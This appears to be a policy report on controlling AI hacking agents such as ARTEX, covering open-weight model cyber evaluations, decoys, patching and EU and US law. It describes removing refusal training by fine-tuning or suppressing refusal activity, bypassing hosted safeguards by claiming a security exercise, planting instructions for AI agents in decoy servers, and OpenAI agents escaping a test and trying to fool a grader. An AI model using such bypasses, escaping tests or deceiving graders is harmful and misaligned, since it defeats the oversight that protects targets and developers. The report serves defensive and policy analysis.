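Tracing an attack back from the victim would not always identify the right machine to shut down, either. In the campaign that Wiz investigated most closely, the operator sent almost every request through a different address belonging to a home or an internet provider, using more than 220 addresses against one target. The victim could block each address, but the server running ARTEX was not at any of them.

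In the ConnectWise attack, other companies had more useful controls. Microsoft runs the service that received the sign-in attempts, and ConnectWise was responsible for the identities that the attackers abused. ConnectWise suspended its cloud backup service. The suspension could close that route for every customer at once, but it also took the service away from honest customers and could not undo access that Storm-0940 had already gained elsewhere.

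When Microsoft published its findings on October 21, Storm-0940 had been using ARTEX since at least September. Google published *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), a guide to defending against such intrusions, on October 30. The FBI issued a notice in November, more than a month after ARTEX's author had withdrawn the code. These publications help only the owners of target systems who act on them.

### Whether use fell

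All the available measures suggest that use rose. Researchers at the security company Intezer searched records of the public internet from June 1 to November 24 for the icon that ARTEX consoles share. They found consoles at 8,427 addresses, 7,596 of which first appeared after the withdrawal. Fewer than ten new addresses appeared each week in August, compared with 900 to 1,300 a week after October 8. About 4,200 consoles were online in the final week.

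Some of these consoles belong to researchers and authorised testers, and a console that moves to another server is counted twice. Defenders probably account for part of the growth, because the October news gave them a reason to install and study ARTEX. The count also misses private installations behind firewalls.

The withdrawal may not have caused the increase. Intezer's figures imply that 831 consoles appeared before October 8. There were so few in August that most must have appeared in September and early October, at an average of around 150 a week. So ARTEX was already spreading quickly, and the English translation and news of the attacks then brought it to more people. Withdrawing the code in August would have had a better chance of limiting its spread, although anyone who still had a copy could have published it again.

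Reports of actual intrusions rose too. By the end of October, Wiz had linked nine disclosed incidents at AI developer platforms to a trend of attacks by AI agents. McCarthy and Ramati counted another 20 related incidents over about the next three weeks, and requests to Wiz's response team for help tripled. These figures cover several frameworks, and greater public attention may have led more victims to come forward, but they are still better evidence of increased harm than the number of consoles.

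### Similar frameworks

Attackers who lost access to ARTEX would have plenty of alternatives. Cisco Talos found more than 700 reachable installations of PentAGI, which shows the operator a graph of the attack as it develops. HexStrike AI connects security tools to general programs such as Claude Code. Talos has seen another framework, Hephaestus, automate a whole attack chain, and operators can control it entirely through the messaging app Telegram. Talos expects later frameworks to steal data and launch ransomware without human help.

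Investigators have already connected some of the alternatives to real intrusions. Elastic's *CyberStrikeAI hit AWS* documents a 16-day intrusion that used the CyberStrikeAI framework and involved eight identities in four Amazon cloud accounts. Other attackers used AntiFox, a modified copy of ARTEX, to look for cloud credentials, according to TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers to carry out theft*.

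On December 5 the FBI widened its warning from ARTEX to this whole class of tools. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) adds law enforcement to the sectors under attack but gives no count of incidents. "Super intelligence" is the US administration's new term for AI. Earlier that week, the US cybersecurity agency CISA said it had responded to incidents at federal, state and local bodies and at operators of critical infrastructure, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026). Attackers could have carried on with one of the other frameworks even if GitHub had removed every copy of ARTEX in October.

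## What control remains when the attacker runs everything privately?

An ARTEX operator usually buys access to a model from a host and rents a server, so at least two companies can refuse service. An attacker who has an open-weight model and machines that can run it doesn't need those companies.

### Why hosted safeguards don't carry over

The attacker downloads the model's files to a private machine and sets the framework to use that machine instead of a host. The rest of the agent works as before.

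Most of a host's controls stop working when an attacker runs the model privately, because classifiers, monitoring and account bans all depend on requests passing through the host's servers. The developer can take down the download page, but copies that people have already downloaded will still work.

Refusal training is part of the model's weights, so it comes with the download, but the attacker can change the weights. The usual method is fine-tuning, a short round of extra training on examples in which the model complies with harmful requests. Another is to find the pattern of internal activity that accompanies a refusal and suppress it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes refusal training as often easy to reverse with access to the weights.

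Many attackers won't need to go that far. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's hacking tasks but complied after a few repeated requests. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused nothing and needed no jailbreak, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

The same properties make these models useful to defenders. A company can keep its data on its own machines and rely on a model that no provider can change or withdraw, as Hugging Face did in July.

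### How far open-weight models trail

Evaluators measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by counting the months between the release of an open-weight model and that of the closed model it has just matched. In July 2026 AISI used 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and some long attacks on simulated networks. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) made a similar comparison in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, used an index of hacking ability.

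| Evaluator | Open-weight model | What it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 on short tasks, Opus 4.5 on simulated networks | 4 months; just under 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | The best closed models of early 2026 | 6–7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5, on three new simulated networks | About 5 months, counting from the release of the weights |

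The lag varies with the skill. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Long attacks are harder for it. In tests by the security company Irregular, it completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was still Irregular's best result for an openly available model.

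Open-weight models can also improve quickly. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports the results of a joint AISI and CAISI test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July. On 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 averaged 32.2% and never gained full control, while the leading US models averaged 76.2% and gained full control in 20 cases. On a 32-step network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts.

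Five months later AISI tested its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on harder networks. One of them, Doing Life, has antivirus software on every machine, cryptographically signed traffic and no weak login methods. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, too small a difference to rank them. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a successful run cost about $42. AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards for the test but used Kimi as Moonshot sells it, so the public could get this performance from Kimi but not from Mythos 5.

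Neither model completed Zero Energy, which GPT-6 Astra solved in every completed run, so the best closed models are still well ahead. If the lag stays at four to seven months, an open-weight model would match GPT-6 Astra in the first half of 2027. This is an extrapolation, and AISI says it is uncertain whether the gap will change.

Open-weight models are also cheaper to use. In July AISI estimated that a long attack using 100 million tokens would cost $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These estimates use hosts' advertised prices. An attacker with private machines would instead pay for hardware and electricity, which could cost more or less depending on how heavily the machines are used.

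### Safeguards meant to survive modification

Some researchers try to build safeguards that an attacker can't train away. In one approach, the developer imitates the attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjusts the model's parameters so that the safeguard survives. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) retested two such methods in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and found that small changes to the attacker's fine-tuning could defeat them.

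Another approach leaves dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered information related to biological weapons out of the data for several small models. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the missing subject, but they could still use the information if someone put it in the prompt.

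Moonshot tried something similar for hacking by removing attack-related material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training before publishing the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real flaws, a version trained with the material solved 90.5% of tasks and the published version solved 81%, about a tenth fewer. The published version was still far better at hacking than its predecessor, Kimi K3, which solved 33.3%.

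Hacking is probably harder to filter out than biology because it depends so much on reading and writing code, which is what developers most want their models to do well. An agent can also look up attack techniques online, much as the filtered biology models could use information in a prompt. Moonshot's figures don't show how easily an attacker could train the missing skill back in.

*Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) recommends controlling specific dangerous capabilities instead of whole models. Moonshot tried to do this with a filter. The filter slightly weakened Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the model still matched Mythos 5.

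### Delaying the spread

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy sorts countermeasures against highly autonomous hacking agents into four aims. "Delay" means slowing the spread of the models, "defend" means removing weaknesses from targets, "detect" means noticing an attack, and "disrupt" means cutting off the resources an attack needs. The institute calls its measures starting points rather than validated solutions.

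Delay is the best-tested of these aims because evaluators can measure the lag. Most of the lag exists because developers keep their weights secret, and it would vanish for any model whose weights someone stole.

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights has the most control just before release, when it can see its own test results and can wait, remove skills or cancel. Afterwards it sees very little. In August the Chinese developer Z.ai judged GLM-5.3 so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. It then published them under a licence that lets almost anyone use and change them, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

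Two weeks gave the partners time to test the model but did little to help those with flaws to repair. By November Anthropic knew of repairs for only about one in eight of the open-source vulnerabilities it had disclosed. Z.ai also had a reason not to wait longer. Baptista and Chen reported its argument that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too.

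One developer's restraint has a limited effect if others publish similar models. On Moonshot's test, the rival DeepSeek V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%, higher than the filtered Kimi. An attacker put off by Moonshot's filter could download DeepSeek's model instead.

Distribution sites such as Hugging Face can see who uploads a model, how often people download it and, if downloads require a login, which accounts download it, but not what anyone does with it later. Hugging Face can also disable downloads, as it did in 2022 for GPT-4chan, a model trained on abusive forum posts. GitHub, by contrast, left the popular translation of ARTEX online.

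Removing a file from a website doesn't keep it out of circulation for long once many people want it. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers it approved, and within about a week someone had leaked them through a file-sharing network. A site could still hinder beginners by removing modified models that no longer refuse harmful requests, because a beginner would have to find such a model rather than make one, as an expert can.

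Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, defends openness by arguing that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. That is a good argument for keeping security tools available, but a weaker one for a model copy whose only special feature is that it never refuses.

### Companies that host open-weight models

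Many attackers who could run an open-weight model privately still pay a company to host it, because the hardware is expensive. The host could screen their requests.

Hosts have made little use of this power. Z.ai said that it screens risky requests to GLM-5.3 and monitors the model's work. But *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that no provider's safeguards, including Z.ai's, triggered when Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build attacks on the Firefox browser. The researchers told the model that the work was a security exercise, a claim that a criminal could also make.

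Anthropic's researchers found GLM-5.3's safeguards just as weak. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report bypassing them in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and so has an interest in this comparison, but Epoch AI's experience is consistent with it.

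If hosts became stricter, more attackers would have to run the model on machines they rent or own, which would make sellers of computing power much more important.

### Cutting off computing power and money

The hardware an attacker needs depends on the model's size. Kimi K3, which K3.1 Pro builds on, has nearly three trillion parameters. In a common compressed format that uses half a byte per parameter, its weights take up about 1.5 terabytes of memory, which requires one of the largest AI servers or several smaller ones. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, so its weights take up about 160 gigabytes in the same format. They fit on a few data-centre chips or, at lower speed, on an expensive desktop computer.

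Few criminals own a machine that can run Kimi K3 well, so most would have to rent or steal one. That gives sellers of computing power some control over attackers who want the largest models and much less over those content with GLM-5.3.

A seller of computing power knows a customer's payment details, how many chips they rent and how much traffic leaves the machines. It usually doesn't know which model is running or what the prompts contain, and honest customers have good reasons to keep this information private. To the seller, a hacking campaign can look like a small AI company's work. The seller's most practical controls are therefore to check who its customers are and to act quickly when a victim reports an attack.

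The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy recommends stricter identity checks on buyers of computing power, but no one has published a measurement of how many attackers these checks would stop. An attacker can use a false identity, find a seller in a country with looser rules or take over an honest customer's account, which has already passed the checks. Several of the 2026 attackers stole access to AI models in much the same way. A seller would also have to watch for sudden changes in how verified customers use its machines.

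Payment companies see even less of the attack. A card company sees that somebody paid a server company, but not what the server did. The sums are also too small to stand out. Epoch AI spent about $1,000 on computing to break a Firefox release.

Payment services have a better chance of catching the proceeds. A criminal who collects a ransom in cryptocurrency usually wants to turn it into ordinary money, and an exchange that checks its customers can freeze the funds. Criminals respond by moving to exchanges that don't check. The US Treasury sanctioned one of these, Garantex, in 2022, and police took down its websites in March 2025. A successor called Grinex took over its customers. Payment controls also don't stop spies, who want data rather than a ransom.

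### Recognising an agent by its traces

The owner of a targeted network can monitor it no matter who supplied the agent. Frameworks tend to leave recognisable traces, such as default settings, a fixed order of tools or many commands in quick succession. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time* that Amazon executives say attackers can move quickly and blend in even when their tools leave such traces.

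Traces left by a particular framework can help defenders detect careless attackers, but anyone can edit a free framework's code to change its default settings, or tell the agent to work more slowly. Suspicious behaviour is harder to disguise, because even a slow agent has to look for passwords, log in to machines that its stolen account has never used, and collect data in one place. Administrators do some of these things too, so raising an alarm each time will produce many false ones.

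Decoys avoid much of this problem. Suppose the manufacturer's database server holds a file with an administrator's password that opens nothing. No employee has a reason to use it, so if someone tries to log in with it, an intruder has almost certainly read the file.

A decoy can also help show whether an intruder is an AI agent. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, put deliberately vulnerable servers on the internet and hid instructions in their responses. A human attacker would probably ignore an odd instruction in a server's reply, but an AI agent might follow it. Kamlovskaya reports in *Autonomous AI hacking agents* that the servers recorded over eight million attempted interactions in three months, eight of which may have come from AI agents. That was before free frameworks such as ARTEX spread, so the share from AI agents is probably much higher now.

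Current models are bad at avoiding traps. When testers mixed decoys with real weaknesses in the same data and had AI models choose what to exploit, the models often noted that something looked like a trap. They chose it anyway in about 73% of those cases and avoided it in only 20%. Models that were better at recognising traps were not noticeably better at avoiding them.

The same models spotted about 77% of the real weaknesses, compared with 44% for people. A decoy is therefore useful for detecting an attack but unreliable for stopping one, because the agent may also find the real flaw. Developers could also train later models to avoid traps, so decoys may become less effective at detecting attacks.

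### Isolating machines automatically

An alarm is useful only if it triggers a response in time. Suppose an agent reaches the manufacturer's database server at 2 a.m. and tries the decoy password twenty minutes later. At the pace of some ARTEX intrusions, it could have an administrator's rights by 5 a.m. If the security team first reads its alerts at 8 a.m., the agent could already have had those rights for three hours.

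With automatic isolation, a rule triggered by the decoy login would cut the server off from the rest of the network at 2.20 a.m. The agent could still damage that server and would keep any data it had already sent out, but it could no longer use the server to reach other machines. Isolation works equally well against hosted and private models, because the manufacturer cuts its own connections.

If the manufacturer's database handles orders, isolating it by mistake could stop deliveries until someone arrives to check. A hospital can't let software disconnect a machine that is monitoring a patient. Each organisation has to decide in advance which machines it can do without for a few hours, and let only reliable alarms, such as those from decoys, trigger isolation.

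AISI's results don't show how much isolation would help, because nobody was defending its simulated networks. Testing the same agent against the same network with and without automatic isolation would be more useful to defenders than another test on an undefended network.

### Why victims shouldn't strike back

*ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Can Be Hacked* (Jungco, 2026) reports that researchers have found security flaws in ARTEX itself. A victim might be tempted to use one of these flaws to enter the attacker's console, delete the stolen data and stop the agents.

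In most countries, it is a crime to enter someone's computer without permission, even if they attacked first. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act has no exception for victims. The attack may also have come through an innocent person's computer. A company that struck back at the home internet addresses used in one ARTEX campaign would have attacked bystanders, some probably in other countries, and could have destroyed evidence that the police needed.

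The safer course is to block the traffic, save the records and report the server to the company that rents it out. Planting misleading text on the victim's own network for an agent to read is less clearly safe. Text that wastes the agent's time resembles an ordinary decoy, but text that makes the agent delete files on the attacker's machine comes much closer to breaking into that machine. A company should get legal advice before trying the latter.

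### Repairing flaws before an agent uses them

A fix protects against every agent, including undetected ones. But publishing it also reveals to attackers where the flaw was. Users remain exposed during the patch gap, the time between a fix being published and reaching their machines.

Mozilla publishes changes to Firefox's code before it ships them to users. Ament and colleagues tested how well GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, can exploit this gap. They gave it only information that was public when each version of Firefox came out, and up to 48 hours to find an attack. The model had to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker without the visitor doing anything further.

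GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26, with the fastest success taking 12 hours. In one case it worked out from an upcoming fix how to read and change the browser's memory, but Firefox's other protections still blocked access to the file. The model diagnosed the crashes, dropped approaches that failed and added stages until the attack worked. The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on October 27.

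A beginner would spend more than the $1,000 that each attack cost. The whole Firefox project cost over $100,000, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. A similar sum spent on Google Chrome produced no working attack, but the researchers don't take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe from better instructions or stronger open-weight models.

They recommend that software makers keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, and then get them to users faster. They also advise against publishing several fixes at once if an attacker could combine the flaws. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, but GLM-5.3 needed less than two days.

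Keeping fixes private is harder for open-source projects, whose volunteers often work in public. It may also become less effective for everyone else. Anthropic has shown that Mythos can work out what changed in a Windows update from the finished program, without the source code. If open-weight models learn to do this too, attackers will be able to start working out the flaw as soon as the first user receives the update.

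### The cost to small defenders

These defences are hardest for the organisations with the least staff. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a group that studies AI risks, thinks Delangue overstates how much open models benefit defenders. He argues that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Delangue's argument applies much better to Hugging Face, which had engineers who could run GLM-5.2 during an attack, than to a rural hospital.

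Cheap agents also make small organisations more attractive targets. AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to attack The Last Ones, a small company network. Few experts would spend that long on a business with little to steal. If an agent can do comparable work for about $42, even a small ransom would pay for many failed attempts.

The Five Eyes intelligence alliance has called on organisations to prepare. According to Lawfare, the alliance reasons that governments can no longer limit powerful hacking models to people with good intentions. That is probably true of models already released, but a warning is little help to a clinic that has no one to install its updates.

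Outside help may also be scarce when many organisations need it at once. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that a wave of serious vulnerabilities strained incident responders in October. Lambert thinks the strain shows the system working, as more people and money go into repairs. But a small company without a response firm on contract could wait longer for help.

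Small defenders can share some of the work. Duke Code+'s *BEE-WARE* describes a project that uses AI to build decoys for a shared defence system called STINGAR. When an attacker interacts with a decoy, the system blocks them at more than 80 universities. A college with no specialist can benefit when a much larger one detects an attacker, although an attacker who changes address for each target will get past the block.

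Software suppliers can help most by installing updates automatically, because the customer then doesn't need to know that a flaw exists. Some equipment can't be updated this way. A hospital may own a scanner whose maker has approved only one old version of its software, and a factory may run machines that it can stop for repairs only once a year. The owner has to keep such equipment on a separate network with as few connections as possible, and someone has to check that nobody has added more.

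## Who does the law require to supply controls?

Since 2025 the European Union and several American states have required some precautions against AI hacking before any harm occurs. Almost all of these duties fall on the developers of the most capable models. A host that screens requests for attacks, or a factory that isolates its old machines, may be doing so purely by choice.

### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

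The EU's AI Act binds any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market, wherever the company is based. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning they are capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations poses systemic risk.

*Article 55* requires the developers of these models to test them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the models and the machines they run on. The risks include cyber offence and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Developers therefore have to plan for criminals who use their models as hacking tools and for agents that break into systems unasked.

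A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 turns these broad duties into steps, and following it is the simplest way to show compliance. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*, a signatory must write a safety framework and assess its model before putting it on the market, then keep monitoring it afterwards. It must make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, or within two if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judges that the code's safety chapter goes far beyond the industry's existing practice.

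Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have signed the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. As of January 2026, Meta, Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not, according to an online encyclopedia's entry on the code. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act, but they have to find their own way to prove that they do.

The Act exempts developers of open-weight models from some of its lighter duties but, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, not from its duties on systemic risk. If Kimi K3.1 Pro counts as a model with systemic risk, Moonshot had to assess and reduce its hacking risks before offering the weights in Europe. The code also calls for safeguards that withstand jailbreaks and fine-tuning, taking into account how the developer releases the model. No known safeguard on a strong open-weight model reliably withstands fine-tuning, so a signatory that published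 the weights of a model as good at hacking as Mythos 5 would struggle to meet this standard.

### What the Commission can do

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Its AI Office can now demand information, require access to a model for testing and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The Commission says it will try technical discussions with developers first.

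The power to withdraw a model would work well against a hosted model such as Fable 5.2, but not against copies of an open-weight model that people already have.

The AI Office has few people to enforce the law. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported 36 people in the unit that holds the new powers, and Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. A panel of 60 independent experts advises the office. The office has also opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers at AI companies.

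Without enough staff, the office has to rely on what developers tell it. In November, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers wrote an open letter asking EU leaders to build the capacity to check developers' claims, such as their test results. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

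### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office also asked developers of models with systemic risk extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

The office then turned to the summer's break-ins. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, but the office found them insufficient and sent both companies requests. In November the Commission followed up by asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

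*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December 2026 or slip to January. The Commission says only that it is assessing the replies, and it has not found that either company broke the law.

The main legal obstacle is the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such work. He thinks it is a stretch to say an agent has been put into service because it escaped from a test. An unnamed Commission official replied that the office won't police testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable once an escaped model affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging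 Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The wording of the exemption favours Scannell, because the exemption depends on whether the model has reached the market, not on the effects of the test. It does exclude testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines that as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which doesn't describe an accident well.

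The Commission has two better arguments. First, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, points out that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack, is a released product available in Europe. OpenAI therefore has duties for Sol whatever the status of its research model. This argument covers only part of the incident, since most of the agents ran on the research model. The exact dates may also matter, because Sol's wider release came in July.

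The other argument concerns internal use. Under the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model can count as placed on the market when its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Purely internal processes are exempt, unless the model poses systemic risk. If OpenAI had used the research model for ordinary internal work as well as tests, it might have had duties for that model too.

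Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks the attack probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. He considers this a structural gap, because developers run their most demanding tests before release. He argues that aviation handles the problem better because independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as on certified ones. He wants the Commission to create a reporting route for incidents in testing. That seems sounder than stretching the current text to cover them, a reading that a court might reject after years of argument.

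The exemption is irrelevant to models already on sale. When a customer uses Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra to attack a European company, the legal question is whether the developer had assessed and reduced that risk well enough.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new model, and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. The law also protects whistleblowers. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

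SB 53 covers hacking only narrowly. It requires a framework for dealing with "catastrophic risk", which means the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack on that scale falls within the definition if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. Little of the hacking reported so far would qualify. The ransoms demanded in the 2025 Claude Code extortion campaign were far below $1 billion, and people approved the main steps of the Chinese espionage campaign.

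The incident-reporting rule has a similar limit. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack on Hugging Face caused neither. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents did try to fool a grader, but it is debatable whether their behaviour met the rest of that definition.

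New York modelled the final version of its RAISE Act closely on California's law. From January 1, 2027, developers with over $500 million in revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. New York has already opened registration for these developers, and a new office in its Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation.

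Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day and imposes similar duties. Unlike the other two, it also requires large developers to undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028. It is the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). An auditor could check whether a developer's classifiers and account monitoring work as its published framework describes, which a regulator could not tell from the framework alone.

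The revenue test keeps the heaviest duties off small companies. It also lets a developer with modest sales publish a very capable hacking model without writing a framework. The EU's rules don't have this gap because they depend on the model's abilities, not its developer's income.

### Orders, promises and bills in Washington

No U.S. federal statute requires developers to control hacking by their models. An executive order of June 2, 2026, set up a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. Executive orders direct federal agencies, so only Anthropic's promise commits it to taking part in the clearinghouse.

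The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on September 29, is also voluntary, so a company that ignored it would not be breaking the law. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, on January 31, 2027. The accord could bring audits to these companies a year before Illinois requires them.

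Existing consumer law gives the government some leverage. On October 14 the Federal Trade Commission legally demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny cites. The commission can act against companies that mislead or unfairly harm consumers, but this power is poorly suited to a case like Hugging Face, where the main victim was another business.

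Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by December 4, and none is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for testing and let the government block dangerous models. All three would leave stricter state laws in place, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), in the newsletter Transformer.

| Proposal | Status | How it differs from the others |
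|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Proposal, not law | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Proposal, not law | A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft, not law | Puts government evaluators inside companies and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow; most measures start after 18 months |

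The MONITOR Act would have the clearest effect on open-weight models, because it would apply before the weights are public. But it could do little about weights that a foreign developer publishes abroad. Approval also would not have prevented the dispute over Fable 5, because Amazon's researchers bypassed its safeguards only after release.

### Rules on hacking tools

Governments regulated hacking software long before it contained AI. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 states that coordinate export controls, agreed to control exports of systems made to create, direct or deliver "intrusion software". Intrusion software gets past a computer's defences to take data or run an outsider's instructions. A company in a member state may need a licence to sell such a system abroad, and risks prosecution if it sells without one.

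These controls could cover a commercial hacking framework, but they usually don't cover a free one, because the agreement exempts software that anyone can obtain and pass on without restriction. ARTEX's author published it openly, and the author's country, China, is not a member of the group. The controls suit a spyware company that sells to a few governments much better than a framework that thousands of people copy from GitHub.

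The history of these rules also shows the risk of drafting them broadly. In 2015 the US government proposed its own version. Security companies objected that they would need licences for everyday work, such as discussing a newly found flaw with a colleague in another country. The government dropped the draft, and in 2017 the Wassenaar members added exceptions for disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to incidents. The US rule took effect in 2022 with wide exceptions for defensive work.

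Britain and France began a second effort in 2024, the Pall Mall Process, which deals with the market in commercial hacking tools and services. More than 20 governments initially supported its *Code of Practice for States* (2025), which recommends that states oversee their own use of these tools, buy from responsible suppliers and hold abusers to account. The code is voluntary and has no penalties. Its approach could still be useful for AI agents, because governments are major customers and can refuse to buy from a supplier whose agents lack scope checks and reliable logs.

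A US presidential memorandum of August 2026 orders a programme in which approved private companies would conduct cyber surveillance and cyberattacks against foreign criminal groups, under federal control. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations*, by a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, explains that any foreign group that commits cybercrime against American interests qualifies as a target unless it is part of a foreign government or wholly directed by one. If intelligence agencies can't show a link to a government, the companies may treat the group as a target.

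The memorandum prohibits operations that are likely to kill or seriously injure people, or to amount to an armed attack under international law, but it doesn't prohibit the use of AI agents. An agent that strayed from its target during an operation could damage an innocent company's systems or provoke a foreign state, which is far more serious than the same mistake in a penetration test.

Just Security therefore proposes extra conditions for AI operations. Companies would first test the agents on realistic simulated networks, and senior officials would certify the agents and tell Congress. Operators would have to monitor agents in real time, be able to shut them down and keep logs that nobody can alter. Companies would have to report any operation that exceeded its limits and would face stronger penalties for negligence. If the government adopted these conditions, its contractors would have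 detailed duties as operators of hacking agents, but an ordinary security firm testing a manufacturer's systems would not.

### Who is left out

The emphasis on large developers leaves several other parties with few duties or none.

Framework authors are the clearest case of developers whom the law doesn't require to supply controls. The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) binds only the developers of models with systemic risk and doesn't cover the systems that others build around those models. The AI Act does cover agents as AI systems, but its demanding rules for systems apply only to a list of high-risk uses, which doesn't include penetration testing. Those rules won't apply until December 2027. The Act also exempts most free and open-source systems. According to the European Commission, an agent's ability to use tools can count towards classing the underlying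 model as a systemic risk, but that adds to the duties of the model's developer, not the framework's author.

The law also mostly leaves out companies that resell access to someone else's open-weight model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model takes over the developer's duties if its changes use more than about a third of the computing power used in the original training. Fine-tuning a model to stop refusing requests takes a tiny fraction of that. A reseller could therefore remove a model's safeguards, sell the result and have none of the duties in Article 55. The state laws similarly apply to the company that trained the model.

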